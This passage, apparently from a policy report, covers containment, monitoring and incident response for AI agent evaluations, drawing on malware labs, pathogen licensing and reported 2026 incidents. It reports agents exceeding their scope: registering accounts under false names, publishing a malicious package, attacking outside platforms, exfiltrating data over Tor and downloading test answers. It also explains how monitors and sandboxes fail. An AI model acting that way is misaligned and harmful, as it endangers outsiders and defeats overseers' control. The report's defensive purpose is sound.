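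The copy must have no connection to the real registry, though, or an agent could use it to escape the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did with a package service. A private copy also lacks the public site's millions of users, and an agent may notice that its maintainers' disagreements all relate to the test.

Marked accounts would keep the agent on the real platform but let the platform's staff see who was responsible for it. GitHub similarly recommends that bounty researchers add a special email address to their accounts so that staff can distinguish them from attackers. The address doesn't exempt them from GitHub's terms, but the separate bounty safe harbour includes a limited exemption from some site policies, so a written exemption for evaluators would have some precedent.

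Permission for evaluators to run agents from marked accounts would have to be much narrower than evaluators might like. GitHub could let a marked account work inside projects that the evaluator owns, but it warns bug bounty researchers that it can't bind third parties, which would include the maintainers of other projects. A mark also fails if the agent can register an unmarked account, as AISI's agent did several times under false names. PyPI has even less reason to offer marked accounts, because automated systems may install a package regardless of its label.

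An evaluator who wants to find out whether an agent will deceive people could pay volunteers to maintain projects on a private copy of GitHub. Unlike the Storm study, this test doesn't need unsuspecting people. It measures what the agent does, so it doesn't matter much if the maintainers are more suspicious than usual.

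## Qualifying the laboratory and its staff

A network owner deciding whether to allow a risky test will want to know whether the people running it are competent. Several schemes in security testing certify laboratories or individual testers. Most check that results are sound or that staff are skilled. Only two of the schemes below, a set of industry principles and a small European certificate, directly address the danger that harmful software gets out, and neither is legally required.

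### Schemes for testing laboratories

Laboratories that compare antivirus products routinely run live malware, because letting an attack happen is the most realistic way to test whether a product stops it. In 2008 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which brings together antivirus makers and testers, adopted ten principles for this work. The first principle in AMTSO's *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018) is that testing must not endanger the public. Testers must follow "appropriate procedures" to avoid releasing samples by accident and must not create new malware for a test.

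AMTSO explains "appropriate procedures" only as the industry's standard best practices. Its *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), which covers running live malware, leaves most of the decision about internet access to the tester, who can allow only outgoing web traffic, simulate the internet, or use a slow connection. A slow connection would weaken a flood of traffic but might not stop a single targeted break-in, which may need very little data. According to the guidance, there is no "right" setup, so testers should make an informed choice and document it.

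The ban on new malware would be hard to apply to AI agents. An agent that breaks into a system on its own often writes new attack code, and the test may be meant to find out whether it can. AMTSO's members objected to new malware partly because more than enough samples were already in circulation, but existing samples don't show an evaluator what a new model can invent.

AMTSO also checks whether individual public tests comply with its much more detailed *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019). The standard is about fairness between testers and the companies whose products they test. At least five business days before a test starts, the tester must give those companies a plan describing the method, the test environment and where the samples came from. A notice near the front warns that the standard does not assure accurate results or "ensure the security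 of any party".

A safety reviewer could still use some of this paperwork, because the plan has to describe the machines and the standard advises testers to log the malware's network activity. But the antivirus companies receive the plan in advance, while other people may not see it until the tester publishes the results, which is too late for anyone whose computer the malware has reached.

Testing laboratories of every kind can be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). An accrediting body assesses the laboratory against the standard, which requires it to be impartial, document the skills each job requires and authorise particular staff to do particular work. The laboratory also has to control access to its premises and prevent contamination. Contamination here means anything that could spoil a result, so preventing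 it is different from containment.

Earlier editions of ISO/IEC 17025 explicitly excluded safety requirements on the operation of laboratories. The American National Standards Institute's catalogue quotes this exclusion from the 1999 edition, and the IAEA's *More on the ISO/IEC 17025:2005* repeats it for the 2005 edition. The 2017 edition dropped the exclusion from its scope. It requires laboratories to plan for risks, but each laboratory decides which risks need attention.

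An audit under this standard might still have caught the mistaken internet access in Irregular's tests. The standard counts software as equipment and requires the laboratory to verify that equipment meets its specification before using it. If the specification calls for an offline test, the laboratory has to check that the test is offline. An auditor would care because an unplanned connection can ruin the measurement.

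ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by Frontier Security, a US testing firm. The firm had left GitHub reachable so that the test machines could maintain their software packages. The model downloaded the answers to the test from GitHub instead of solving the task.

An auditor concerned only with accuracy would object to Frontier Security's connection and to Irregular's, but might well have approved the open access in AISI's tests, because AISI granted it to make the results more realistic. Accuracy and the safety of outsiders both require preventing accidental connections, but they can conflict when a connection is deliberate.

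Accreditation also covers only the work that a laboratory does itself. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory cannot claim conformity for testing that it continually outsources. A developer's own accreditation would therefore not have covered tests that it regularly outsourced to Irregular.

Accrediting bodies can add rules for a particular field. The US accreditation programme for laboratories that test cryptography and other security products combines a general handbook with a specialised one (NIST, 2022). A specialised handbook for laboratories that run dangerous software could include rules on containment, but writing one would require agreement on what counts as adequate containment.

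EICAR, a group of IT security experts, issues a small European certificate for testing laboratories. It certified its first laboratory, AV-Comparatives in Austria, in 2015. AV-Comparatives' *EICAR Trusted IT-Security Testing Lab* (2015) states that certification ensures "responsible handling of viral code", which matters to internet users outside the laboratory, but it doesn't explain how EICAR checked this.

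The scheme also seems to have stayed small. About two years after it began, EICAR had certified one laboratory and was about to finish certifying a second, in Hungary, according to Virus Bulletin's *EICAR trustworthiness strategy and minimum standard*. EICAR's related standard for antivirus products included containment of malicious code among its requirements, but relied on manufacturers to declare their own compliance. Fahs and Paulus (2017), in *EICAR Minimum Standard for IT-Security Products*, reported that manufacturers showed great interest but little commitment. AV-Comparatives' *How can I be sure that your tests are independent and unbiased?* advertises its other certificate, for quality management under ISO 9001. An outside auditor visits every year to make sure the tests are unbiased and of high quality.

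### Certificates for penetration testers

Penetration testers' work resembles an AI agent's more than an antivirus laboratory's does, because testers attack live systems that belong to someone else. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a scheme called CHECK for companies that test government bodies, the rest of the public sector and critical infrastructure (NCSC, *CHECK penetration testing*). According to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025), a government or public-sector system that holds classified data must have a CHECK test.

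CHECK assesses both the company and its staff. The company must submit two recent test reports by its proposed team leader. It must also get the systems that hold its customers' data certified under Cyber Essentials Plus, a British security standard. According to The Cyber Scheme, every tester needs security clearance, which involves government vetting.

The scheme has tightened its requirements for staff. Team leaders have needed a senior professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council since March 2025. Other team members had until March 2026 to get a more junior one, according to *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* by CREST, an industry body that certifies security testers. CREST provides some of the technical exams for these titles, and says holders have to pass a recognised exam every three years to keep them.

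Most of these checks protect the client. Vetting and secure systems keep its secrets safe, and the exams make the tester more likely to find flaws. Third parties benefit mainly because CHECK covers only authorised tests. NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) also provides for a scoping meeting, where a team leader can settle what the team may attack. A good tester who stays within that scope will not attack anyone else's systems.

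An AI evaluator could employ certified testers, but the agent would still choose its own commands. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' university test had to ask before risky actions, whereas an agent may make hundreds of such decisions without asking anyone. Making the agent sit the exam wouldn't help much either, since a pass would mainly show that it was good at breaking into systems. The certificate would be more useful for the person watching the agent, who has to tell attacks on outsiders from those that belong to the test.

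### How the DETER testbed screened malware

DETER was a shared facility in the United States that outside researchers could use over the internet to run security experiments. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security began funding it in 2003. At first its users worked mostly with simulated worms, because an experiment with real malware required disconnecting the whole testbed and took up its staff's time. In 2007 Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden proposed a way to admit some real malware in *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed*.

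An executive committee already reviewed every application to use DETER and assessed the security risk. Malware experiments received closer scrutiny. Under the plan, staff had to make sure new users knew the rules for handling samples. Ostrenga and colleagues assumed that the malware was hostile and that the researchers were honest but might make mistakes. They did not try to guard against a dishonest researcher, because they thought compromised staff could defeat any security.

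They sorted the malware into classes, numbered to correspond loosely to the biosafety levels that biologists use.

| Class | Kind of malware | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays the same from copy to copy, and scanners recognise it | Full support |
| 2 | Changes its outward form, but scanners recognise the decrypted body | Full support |
| 3A | Rewrites itself so that scanners miss some of its forms | Possible for some samples, with extra restrictions |
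| 3B | Infects a machine's hardware, such as the chip that starts it up | Possible for some samples, with extra restrictions |
| 4 | Unknown, including newly discovered samples | Complete isolation from other networks |

The plan was meant for "moderately risky" malware, which Ostrenga and colleagues defined as malware that infects common operating systems and that existing security software can detect. Staff would scan each sample on an isolated machine before loading it into an experiment. If the scanner missed the sample, the experiment could not go ahead.

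This definition classifies a sample by how easily the laboratory can recognise it, with little regard for how much damage it could do. Even WannaCry would probably count as moderately risky today, because scanners detect it easily. DETER adopted the rule because staff had to remove any malware from the results before giving them to the researcher, and they could not reliably remove something their scanner did not detect. If a known sample did escape, people with up-to-date antivirus software would also have some protection. But the rule excluded new malware, which researchers often want to study.

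DETER's isolation had failed only when someone made experimental changes to the software that controlled the testbed, such as adding a feature. Screening the samples and the researchers did nothing to prevent such failures. Ostrenga and colleagues responded by telling staff to keep that software stable while malware was running.

Under these rules an AI agent would belong in class 4. A scanner recognises files that resemble ones already analysed, but an agent can write different code in every run. DETER's plan would have kept such a program off the internet, as it did the samples it admitted. The test machines had no direct route to the internet, and researchers could see and control an experiment only through a tightly restricted remote screen.

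### Licensing laboratories that handle pathogens

A malware laboratory can operate legally without any of these certificates. By contrast, a laboratory in the United States must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before working with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, unless it is exempt. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines this programme for lessons about regulating AI.

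The government keeps a list of more than 80 "select agents", and a laboratory may not possess, use or transfer any of them until it has registered. It applies to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for agents that threaten people, or to an agency of the Department of Agriculture for those that threaten animals or crops. The registration names the agents the laboratory may handle. To work with another, the laboratory has to amend its registration and be inspected again.

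The laboratory appoints an official responsible for compliance. It writes one plan to prevent theft, another to prevent infection and accidental release, and a third for responding to incidents. The FBI runs background checks on the laboratory, the official and everybody who works with the agents.

Inspectors visit a laboratory before its first registration and every three years after that. They also visit at least once in between, often unannounced, and after a serious incident such as the loss or release of an agent. They use checklists based on published biosafety standards, examine the premises and interview staff. If they find serious violations, the programme can suspend or revoke the registration, and the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents concerned. Some experiments, such as giving a pathogen resistance to a drug, need separate approval even in a registered laboratory.

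### Whether the Select Agent Program works

Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the programme has made people safer. Before it, the United States had no nationwide rules on using these agents. From 2003 to 2016, officials suspended or revoked ten registrations. About 300 laboratories were registered in 2016. If the number was similar throughout, officials suspended or revoked an average of about one registration in 420 each year.

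That figure is hard to interpret. It shows that inspectors found serious violations, and at least some of those laboratories would presumably have carried on without the inspections. But it doesn't measure how many accidents the inspectors prevented, and a low number could mean that most laboratories were careful or that inspectors missed things. Comparing accident rates before and after the programme began would provide much stronger evidence.

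The evidence on the restricted experiments is better. Between January 2014 and December 2021, laboratories sent the CDC 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Twenty did need it, and the CDC refused eight of those, all from registered laboratories, because the work could have made a human disease harder to control.

All three people Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed considered registration effective. They were former CDC officials with years of experience of the programme, so they knew it well but may have been inclined to favour it. One, who had moved to a senior job at a high-containment laboratory, complained that a researcher there was facing a year's wait for registration.

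In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of researchers working with select agents reported that the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades that the rules required. One interviewee knew a professor of infectious diseases who avoided the agents because of the regulatory burden. But a 2015 literature review by Morse found contradictory evidence on whether the programme holds back research. The surveys also date from the programme's early years, when laboratories were still paying to bring their buildings up to standard.

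### Where the comparison with pathogens fails

When a biologist registers to work with the Ebola virus, the virus is already known to be lethal, so officials can decide what precautions it needs before work begins. An AI evaluator runs a dangerous-capability test because nobody yet knows what the model can do. If the precautions depend on how dangerous the model is, the evaluator would need the test's result to decide how to run the test.

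The evaluator could estimate the danger from earlier models, but this can go badly wrong, as it did when AISI gave Mythos 5 open internet access. It would be safer to treat every new model as DETER planned to treat unknown malware, by assuming the worst, testing it in isolation, and relaxing the precautions only if the results justify it. This would slow the evaluator down and would depend on the model behaving in isolation roughly as it would online. Evaluators can't assume that it will, because models can recognise a simulation.

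Registering models by name would also be awkward. The list of select agents changes slowly enough for officials to inspect a laboratory that wants to add one to its registration. But developers release new models every few months and test unreleased versions in between. If each version needed its own amendment and approval took a year, the licence would be useless for tests that have to finish before release.

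The Select Agent Program has a similar weakness in biology. Anderson-Samways and Acharya criticise it for covering only pathogens that officials already know to be dangerous, because the worst biological risks may come from engineered pathogens. Experts disagree about the danger of pathogens that nobody has made yet.

Canada deals with this by requiring a licence for potentially dangerous pathogen research in general, including work on engineered pathogens. The applicant has to assess the risks and plan how to control them, from the design of the research to the use of its results. Canada also applies stricter rules to a list of known pathogens. The licence requirement would suit AI better than the American list, because applicants have to assess what could go wrong in their particular project even if officials haven't already classified the hazard.

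But such an assessment can miss a false assumption. Irregular and Anthropic could have analysed the model's abilities in detail and still not noticed that tests they believed to be offline were connected to the internet. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend checklists for known hazards with well-understood controls, and an unintended internet connection is such a hazard. Before each run, somebody can try to reach an outside address from the test machine, which doesn't require judging how dangerous the model is.

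The American rules on transferring select agents are also useful for AI. A laboratory must be registered to possess a select agent, so a registered laboratory cannot lawfully pass one to an unregistered contractor. A similar rule for AI would have required both Anthropic and Irregular to qualify, and an inspector could have asked each who was checking the network.

A developer could impose a condition like this without waiting for a law. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes that people show biosafety certification or give similar assurances before they get access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. The proposal concerns accidents in biology laboratories, but a developer could also ask for proof of containment before giving an outside evaluator a model with its misuse filters switched off.

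### Reputation as a safeguard

The organisations whose tests went wrong in 2026 were among the best qualified in the field: a government institute, leading developers and a specialist contractor that several of them used. ComplexDiscovery notes that the contractor, Irregular, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. A licensing authority that judged applicants by their expertise and standing would probably have approved all of them.

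Some licensing rules are more lenient toward institutions with high standing. Under the Select Agent Program, government agencies and accredited public universities are exempt from the FBI's check on the institution itself, because officials presume they already have similar security. AISI would presumably qualify for that exemption if it were an American biology laboratory. But the check would not have prevented AISI's failure, which came from a judgement about internet access and not from the background of its staff.

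When several developers share a well-regarded contractor, one mistake can also affect them all, as happened with four developers whose models Irregular tested. One of them, Meta, has confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness at another company. Each developer may have been reassured that the others used Irregular too, but that was no evidence that anyone had tested the connection.

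These cases don't prove that reputable evaluators are more dangerous than obscure ones. The well-known organisations run many tests, and several searched their records and published what they found. A less prominent laboratory may have had worse accidents without noticing or reporting them. Keeping incompetent or malicious people away from dangerous models is still sensible, and vetting and exams can help.

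Inspecting the test environment would have been more likely to prevent the 2026 failures than checking who was running it, if inspectors returned often enough. Three years, the interval for renewing a pathogen registration, would be too long, because an approval of AISI's open access given in 2024, when models were much weaker, would still have been valid in July 2026.

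## Containing and watching the run

By 2011, malware researchers had worked out most of the principles for containing programs much simpler than an AI agent. Many of those principles are built into GQ, the malware farm that Kreibich and colleagues had by then run for six years. An inspector could still use these principles to judge an AI evaluation.

### How GQ controls what gets out

A single gateway stands between GQ's infected machines and the internet. Each machine has its own virtual network and can't reach its neighbours unless the analysts allow it. Whenever a machine opens a connection, the gateway passes the details to a separate containment server, which looks up the analysts' rules for that kind of malware and returns one of six verdicts:

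- Forward: the connection goes through unchanged.
- Limit: it goes through at a restricted rate.
- Drop: it goes nowhere.
- Redirect: it goes to a different destination.
- Reflect: it goes to a dummy server inside the farm.
- Rewrite: it goes through, but the containment server changes the contents on the way.

In one example of rewriting, an infected machine requests a program called bot.exe from a website. The containment server changes the request to name another file, then replaces the website's answer with a "not found" error. The gateway also caps the rate of connections, overall and to any one address, whatever the rules allow.

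For a new sample, the analysts start from default deny, which blocks all outgoing traffic that they have not expressly allowed. They then work through four steps:

1. They reflect every outgoing connection to a sink, a dummy server that accepts anything and gives no meaningful reply.
2. They run the sample and examine what it tried to send, looking for the connections that fetch its orders.
3. They write a rule that lets out those connections and as little else as possible.
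4. They run the sample again under the new rule, and repeat the process until only the exchange with the command server reaches the internet.

A careless analyst could do harm at the third step. A bot that fetches its orders over the web might also use web requests to break into databases, so the easy rule of allowing all web traffic could let those attacks through. Kreibich and colleagues would allow only requests that follow the same pattern as the ones that fetch orders.

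This is slow manual work, and analysts can't always reuse old rules, because other people's labels for malware are unreliable. In February 2010 the team ran a sample that sometimes behaved like the MegaD family of bots and sometimes like the Grum family. Rules written for either family would have worked only part of the time. Under default deny, such a mismatch may ruin the experiment but harms nobody, because traffic without a rule stays inside the farm.

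GQ could not automatically check that a rule did what its author intended, which Kreibich and colleagues acknowledge as a deficiency. They relied on hourly and daily activity reports, where an unusual number of forwarded connections could reveal a faulty rule.

### A spam bot inside the farm

One of those reports covers a machine infected with the spam bot Grum. GQ forwarded 682 web connections, all to one command server, and reflected 144,997 mail connections to a dummy mail server. Fewer than one connection in 200 reached the internet. The dummy server deliberately refused some connections but still accepted 93,112 transmissions of spam that would otherwise have gone to strangers. The bot kept receiving commands and sending mail, so the team could study both.

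GQ also managed the infected machine itself. If Grum made no mail connections for 30 minutes, GQ restored the machine to a clean state and infected it again. Under another common rule, GQ shut down any machine that contacted the same recipient too many times a minute.

Rustock, another spam bot, needed different rules. GQ let out 287 of its encrypted connections, passed 788 web requests through a filter that could rewrite them, and again sent the mail to a dummy server.

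### DETER's sealed experiments

The plan for the DETER testbed let no malware traffic out. Ostrenga and colleagues add a strict order of events to GQ's design. The researcher first builds the experiment and tests it without malware. The testbed's control software then puts a firewall around the experiment, and only after that switches on the disk that holds the sample or unlocks the encrypted file. The researcher can't release the malware early because the controls for the disk are outside the experiment.

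During the run, the firewall lets out only the picture on the researcher's remote screen and lets in only keystrokes and mouse movements. A "panic button", also outside the experiment, disconnects the experiment from the rest of the testbed. Afterwards the system wipes the test machines' disks. Ostrenga and colleagues did not want to rely on a single mechanism for any part of this, and they planned to have a team attack the design before routine use.

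### What carries over to AI agents

An evaluator can copy most of the structure. The rules can sit on a gateway that the agent doesn't control, nothing needs to start until the containment is in place, and every run can begin on a clean machine. Separating machines from one another, as GQ did, has become more important since 2011. OpenAI's agents used a shared package service as a message board, and AISI found agents using accounts that earlier ones had left on GitHub. AISI had isolated its agents from its other systems, but that doesn't separate runs that can all write to the same public website.

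Writing a rule for each kind of traffic is much harder with an agent than with malware like Grum, which made two main kinds of connection and repeated them tens of thousands of times. Nobody would have listed in advance the phone-number and email services that Mythos 5 tried before it published its malicious package.

Default deny would still have protected outsiders, since all those requests would have failed. But GQ's cycle of observing and then allowing may never finish, because the next run will need something else. The evaluator either stops adding rules and accepts that the agent can't do some legitimate things, or keeps adding them until the list amounts to open access.

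Rules based on the destination also fail when harmless and harmful requests go to the same place. An agent may have good reason to download a tool from GitHub, but AISI's agent submitted malicious code to a stranger's project there. A rule that allowed only downloads would have stopped that submission, but even a request that looks like a download can be an attack, as Kreibich and colleagues recognised with bots. It is safer to leave GitHub off the list of allowed sites and supply copies of the tools.

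A person could also make the decision. According to Cybersecurity Dive's summary of government guidance on AI agents, five countries recommend human approval where mistakes would have serious consequences, including for some outgoing network connections. In a test, the run could pause whenever the agent tries to reach a new destination. That is feasible for a handful of runs, but an evaluator with thousands would need a large staff, and tired reviewers tend to approve requests. Approving GitHub once would also approve every later request to it, unless the reviewer checked what each one did.

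GQ's assumption that a program can't break out of its virtual machine was reasonable for most spam bots, but it is a poor one for an agent being tested on its skill at breaking into systems.

### What evaluators changed in 2026

After its agents misused their internet access in July, UK AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, and a review of how it designs tests. It reported on 1 October that it had made all three changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The review includes checking that each task has a solution within its scope.

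The institute has tested some questions without using a network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which other language models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing the agent did could affect a real system. GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A simulation like this can show what a model tries to do, but it is less reliable for showing whether the attack would have worked, because another model generates the target's responses and they may not match a real system's.

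OpenAI has published more technical detail than the other evaluators. In August it moved jobs that run model-written code into stronger sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted programs. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, OpenAI also redrew its network boundaries so that breaking into one job would not be enough to reach the internet or its internal networks.

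A second barrier helps most if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose one attack in a hundred gets through each of two barriers. If they fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets through both, but if they run the same faulty software, one in a hundred may still get through.

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to get around safeguards. A high-priority alert pages the security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they have to pause the activity.

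The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. For models at least as capable as Sol, it is compulsory during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve tool use. OpenAI applied the strictest controls to Astra, which was still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to upgraded environments.

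In September OpenAI argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, a full argument about risk backed by evidence. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

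In October OpenAI cut off internet access during frontier training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links this step to the earlier incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company built offline environments for training and evaluation, then had its strongest models attack them. The models' findings concerned escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

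Those findings are a good reason to have models attack the containment before a run, but they don't show that it will hold against the next model, which may be better at hacking than the ones that tested it. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models keep testing the containment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November post summarizing its measures. A Japanese news report on that post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of giving the order.

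Anthropic was less specific in July. It promised continuous monitoring of its test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and more rigorous checks on contractors. It also said that test environments increasingly need to be as secure as any other system its models run in. A capable agent with a way out is dangerous even if it starts in a range full of fictional companies, which had looked low-risk because it held nothing worth stealing.

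### Monitoring a test that looks like an attack

A company can treat password guessing on its network as a warning sign, but an evaluator running a hacking test expects it. The monitor has to pick out the few attacks on outsiders from thousands of intended ones, even though both may use identical commands.

Affected runs can be so rare that even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms. Anthropic's July review found six in 141,006 runs. A monitor that caught 99% of affected runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would catch about six and raise about 1,410 false alarms, so about one alarm in 236 would be real. At half an hour each, the false alarms would take about 705 hours to dismiss. Reviewers who dismiss more than 200 false alarms for every real one will probably start to dismiss real ones too.

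Monitoring where the traffic goes is much easier. In a test that should be offline, any successful connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the agent was doing, and a network log records it. Anthropic thinks that more thorough review of network logs, by itself or its contractor, could have caught its incidents. In July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor, and staff read what the agent had been doing only after that.

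Open internet access makes outbound traffic a weaker warning sign, because legitimate downloads also generate traffic out of the test environment. The monitor then has to judge the agent's actions against the scope of the test. Entering a database may be the purpose of one test and a serious breach in another. A classifier that detects an intrusion from the model's internal activity can't distinguish between these cases unless someone has written down which systems the agent may enter.

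Some evidence suggests that monitors which judge behaviour can work. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But catching known incidents in a replay is easier than catching new ones. In one of the missed cases, the model logged in to other machines of the person it was working for and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter other employees' machines. That may be minor inside one company, but if the machines had belonged to strangers, it would have been the kind of action that evaluators most need to catch.

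Evaluators also have to read transcripts after the run, and these can be extremely long. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps people follow an agent's work, choose which parts to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. Tools like this help evaluators find failures after the run, but the agent may already have caused harm by then.

Even a correct alert can be acted on too late. The package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour, so if a team had taken the full 30 minutes to assess an alert, some of those systems might already have run it. A gateway that blocks the upload doesn't depend on how quickly a team responds.

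### Why a sentence in the prompt is not containment

Instructions in a prompt can influence an agent's behaviour, but a firewall restricts the agent even if it ignores them. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. It applies to tests where a model can run code or use networks, or where the evaluator has reduced the safeguards.

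Clear instructions help, but in the AISI researchers' simulations Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 continuations (12%) when the instructions forbade it. At that rate, if ten agents reached the same point, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one would attack. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and each continuation started just before the attack. Even a much lower rate would be too high for an evaluator who runs a test thousands of times.

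Anthropic thinks its models might have behaved differently if the prompt had correctly told them they were online instead of saying they were offline. An evaluator who writes "you have no internet access" without testing the connection does not contain the agent and, if the statement is false, may remove one of its reasons to stop.

The prompt should be accurate and state the scope, including what the agent must not do to people, but it is only an extra precaution.

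### What an inspector should check before a run

Most of these checks respond to failures that evaluators reported in 2026. The checks on credentials and shutdown follow the Australian guidance, which also recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access.

| Check | What the inspector should see |
|---|---|
| Routes out | A log of somebody trying to reach outside addresses from inside the test machine, by every available route, on the final set-up |
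| Permitted services | For each service the agent may use, a note of what it could reach if it took control of that service |
| Fictional names | A search of real companies, web addresses and software packages for every name in the scenario |
| Scope | One document listing the systems and actions allowed, with the same limits in the agent's instructions and the network rules |
| Task | A record of somebody solving it without leaving the scope |
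| Credentials | A list of every password and access key the agent receives, when each expires and how to revoke it |
| Separation of runs | Evidence that each run starts on a clean machine and that agents in different runs can't exchange data |
| Live monitor | The result of a drill with a harmless staged breach, including how long the alert took |
| Power to stop | The name of the person on duty for each hour of the run, and the date of their last shutdown test |

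The check on names has to cover unregistered names as well as registered ones. The scenario that led Mythos 5 to publish its malicious package included a document with instructions for employees to install a PyPI package that didn't exist, and Mythos 5 used that package's name. A search for existing packages would have found nothing, which might have reassured the evaluator. Web addresses are easier because some endings, such as ".test", are reserved for testing and nobody can register them. For packages, the scenario can use a private registry with no link to the public one.

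The developer and the contractor should go through the list together and both sign the result, since each may otherwise assume the other has tested the connection. They should check the routes again after any change to the set-up because, as at DETER, a software change can break isolation that worked the day before.

The list would have been most useful against the mistaken access at Irregular, where a single successful connection from the test machine would have exposed the problem. It offers less protection against an escape like the one at OpenAI, because the route through the unknown flaw in the package service didn't exist until the agents made it. The second check might have helped there, since it requires the evaluator to assume that the agent takes over the service and ask what it could reach from there. If it could reach the public internet, the service needs another barrier behind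 it or should be removed.

The last check specifies each hour of the run because agents also run outside office hours. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests began on Saturday 25 July, and the alert came the following Tuesday morning.

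## Stopping a run, telling those affected and investigating

When AISI's security monitoring raised the alert on Tuesday 28 July, staff began reading the agents' activity within minutes. According to AISI, within an hour they had ended every run, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. But the agents had already been acting outside their scope for three days, and other evaluators took much longer to notice a failure.

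After noticing an incident, an evaluator has to halt the run, isolate the machines, preserve the records, find and tell the people affected, clean up what the agent left on outside systems, report to the authorities, investigate, and publish. These steps overlap, and some make others harder.

### Who noticed each failure

| Case | Activity began | Who noticed, and when | Halt | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
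|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | About 8 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its own models later | Many runs ended on 12 July, for unclear reasons | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| AISI | 25 July | AISI's security monitoring, 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | GitHub, before publication | By 4 August |
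| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | Anthropic's own review, 23–24 July | 23 July, for all its hacking evaluations | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | Run already over | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Unclear | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Google's Gemini at Irregular | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |

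Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, though it responded quickly once it looked. By then the earliest of the three incidents was about three months old. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that each affected run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone checking the network logs daily could have caught some of the runs in progress.

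Anthropic could not rely on the victims to notice the incidents either. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing when Anthropic reached them, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package, but this evidently did not alert Anthropic, which found the incident in its own transcripts and then told PyPI.

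The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. By then, at least a week had passed since the first problematic behaviour. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI later found that its agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

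An evaluator can't count on the agents to report themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

Google's case took the second longest to become public, after Anthropic's fourth incident. Kerns reports that *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story in September and Google then confirmed it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google in its headline of keeping the matter quiet for months. That is true only if Google knew early on. If it learned from Irregular at about the same time as OpenAI did, the delay was closer to seven weeks.

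### Stopping the run and keeping the evidence

An alert does not stop a run by itself. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. The reviewer should be able to cut the connection before working out what happened, because a false alarm would only interrupt a test.

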